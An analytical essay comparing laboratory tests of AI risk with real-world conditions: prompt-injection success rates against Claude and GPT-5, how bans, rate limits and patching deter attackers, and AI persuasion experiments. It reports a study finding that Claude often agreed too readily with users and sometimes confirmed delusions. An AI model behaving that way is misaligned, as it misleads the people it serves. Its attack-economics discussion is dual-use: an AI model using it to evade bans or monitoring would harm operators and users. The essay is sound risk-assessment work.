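Anthropic says it designed its coding test to favour the attacker. The attacker, an automated program, practised on the same 40 scenarios it would later face, using earlier Claude models, and then had 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target works, and each failed attempt may attract attention.

The value of monitoring depends on how good the attack already is. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and $d$ the chance that a failed attempt leads to a permanent ban. Someone who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

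$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}.$$

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and each failed attempt has a 1% chance of leading to a ban, the attacker succeeds only 9% of the time. Without bans, success would be almost certain eventually. But if the attacker has copied a published method that works on 50% of attempts, the attacker succeeds 99% of the time despite the bans. Bans for failed attempts therefore work well against people who are still searching for a weakness but hardly at all against people who already have one. They also work poorly if a banned user can easily return. With 20 accounts, even the first attacker would succeed about 85% of the time.

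Limits on use have a similar effect. If each account is limited to 100 attempts, an attack that works once in 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding from any one account.

Many targets are not worth attacking. If an attempt costs five cents in time and computing, a method that works once in 1,000 attempts costs $50 per success on average. Many people would spend that to redirect a bank transfer, but not to get a free bag of crisps from an AI shopkeeper. Participants in contests and shop trials had permission to attack, whereas somebody who defrauds a real business may face a lawsuit or prosecution, so the prize has to be worth that risk too.

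Developers can also repair a weakness quickly. According to VentureBeat, outside companies' attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 89% of the time at first and less than 1% after two weeks of patching. The Decoder reports that prompt injection failed against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios of a browser test. Months earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged that the problem might never be fully solved. By the rule of three, up to about 2% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable to the same attacks.

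These figures are less informative about new attacks. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, according to The Decoder. Gray Swan later added new attacks, and Anthropic's September card lists 4.8% for the same model. Anthropic had also changed which safeguards were active, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase. Still, the score depends on the attacks included as well as on the model.

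Newer models are not always more resistant to attack. In the coding test, the attacking program succeeded in 9.3% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without the extra safeguards, compared with 2.7% against the older Opus 5.

All these rates come from tests. Reports of real incidents cannot give an equivalent rate, because nobody counts failed attempts and some successful attacks go unnoticed.

### Getting people to talk to a persuasive AI

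Experiments on AI persuasion differ from real life mainly in that they require people to engage with the AI, whereas people outside a study can close the window. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) required participants to stay on the page with the chatbot or video for at least 30 seconds. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) required a conversation of at least three exchanges.

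*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with about 10,400 people, in which a chatbot was roughly as persuasive as a campaign video. In one experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect had shrunk to about 5 points five weeks later.

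The researchers then advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms, offering $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If the conversation moved those people by a lasting 5 points, the average effect on everyone who saw the advertisement was about 0.04 points (0.009 × 5). At that rate, advertising to 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and win over 57,000 people.

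Chen and colleagues also compared the cost of winning over one person by different methods:

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person won over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through an advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
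| Video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the video only because the table assumes that the chatbot keeps its full effect in real life while the video keeps 1%. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in real life, and their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. At the median estimate, the video would cost about $7 per person won over, and it would be cheaper than every chatbot method if it kept more than about 2% of its effect. It is also doubtful that the chatbot would keep its full effect, because people from the survey site engaged with it more than people who came through Meta.

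Chen and colleagues chose the lowest estimate for video to avoid making ordinary campaigning look too effective. Even so, they concluded that chatbots did not pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods, mainly because campaigns would struggle to get enough people to use the chatbots. A higher estimate for video would strengthen that conclusion.

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same point about online content in general. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. Doubling the effect of each conversation with a model therefore matters less than increasing its number of users a hundredfold.

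People in ordinary life also hear opposing arguments, but most persuasion experiments include no opposing persuader and rarely warn participants. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested a short general warning before the conversation and found that it offered some protection.

### What happens in ordinary conversations

Unlike campaigns, popular AI assistants already have an audience. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to rate each conversation for its potential to distort the person's beliefs, values or actions.

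Severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. An experiment with 1,000 similar conversations would have only about a 53% chance of including even one such case. At 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 such cases would occur every day.

Besides the potential for harm, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as people acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written for them. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. The true rates could be higher, since people may not return to tell the AI what happened.

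The ratings could also be wrong. More than 95% of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that is a loose standard for something so rare. If the AI wrongly rated just one in every 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the cases it rated severe. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these people would have held the same beliefs without the AI.

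The most common problem in the conversations was that the AI agreed too readily with what people already believed, and people often sought that agreement. Most persuasion experiments would largely miss this because they measure movement towards a view that the researchers chose. Many of them also concern politics, whereas moderate or severe potential for distortion was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, compared with below 1% in those about software development.

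Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more positively than average. Training a model to earn good ratings could therefore make the problem worse. Such conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the models had changed or because different people had begun to send feedback.

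### Whether laboratory results understate or overstate the danger

Studies may understate how easily people can exploit or manipulate an AI. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts will show up in a study only by luck, but the public will eventually find it, and one person can then teach it to everyone else. Studies may also overstate the risk, because testers can often try repeatedly without penalty, get quick feedback and attack a system that doesn't change. Real attackers risk bans and prosecution, and the weakness may be repaired before they can profit from it.

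Whether test results overstate or understate the danger depends on what the system controls and how quickly its operator notices a loss. An attacker gains little from an AI shop assistant that can give away snacks, and the owner will soon see that stock is missing. An agent that reads private email is a more attractive target because a single hidden instruction can reach many users, and copying messages leaves the originals in place, so the theft is harder to notice. Test results are more likely to understate the danger for the email agent.

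*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that experiments overstate the danger of AI influence on people. It predicts that most people will continue to see little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve on a large scale. Chen and colleagues' advertising results support this, as does the fading of most effects within months. Anthropic is similarly cautious about its own tests. A version of its model with reduced safety training scored close to the maximum at running simulated influence campaigns, but the company called the result inconclusive because the targets were also simulated.

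The opposite view relies on evidence that AI can change what people do as well as what they think, and on the possibility that these effects build up. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on whether people signed real petitions, although its participants were recruited for the study. Chen and colleagues tested only one conversation per person, but expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. The multi-week trials found growing reliance in some conversations, but did not test whether political persuasion accumulates. Even for partisan news, accumulation is a common assumption that still needs testing, according to Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) in *Dynamic Persuasion*.

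The two views differ most over who does the persuading. A campaign with its own chatbot has to pay for every conversation, and the evidence suggests that this severely limits its reach. The owner of a popular assistant doesn't have this problem, and neither does a government that can tell the owner what the assistant should say. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* itself names state control over AI development as one of the main dangers. An assistant with 100 million users could win over as many people as Chen and colleagues' nationwide advertising campaign (57,000) by shifting opinion an average of 0.06 points, which is far too little for any of these experiments to detect.
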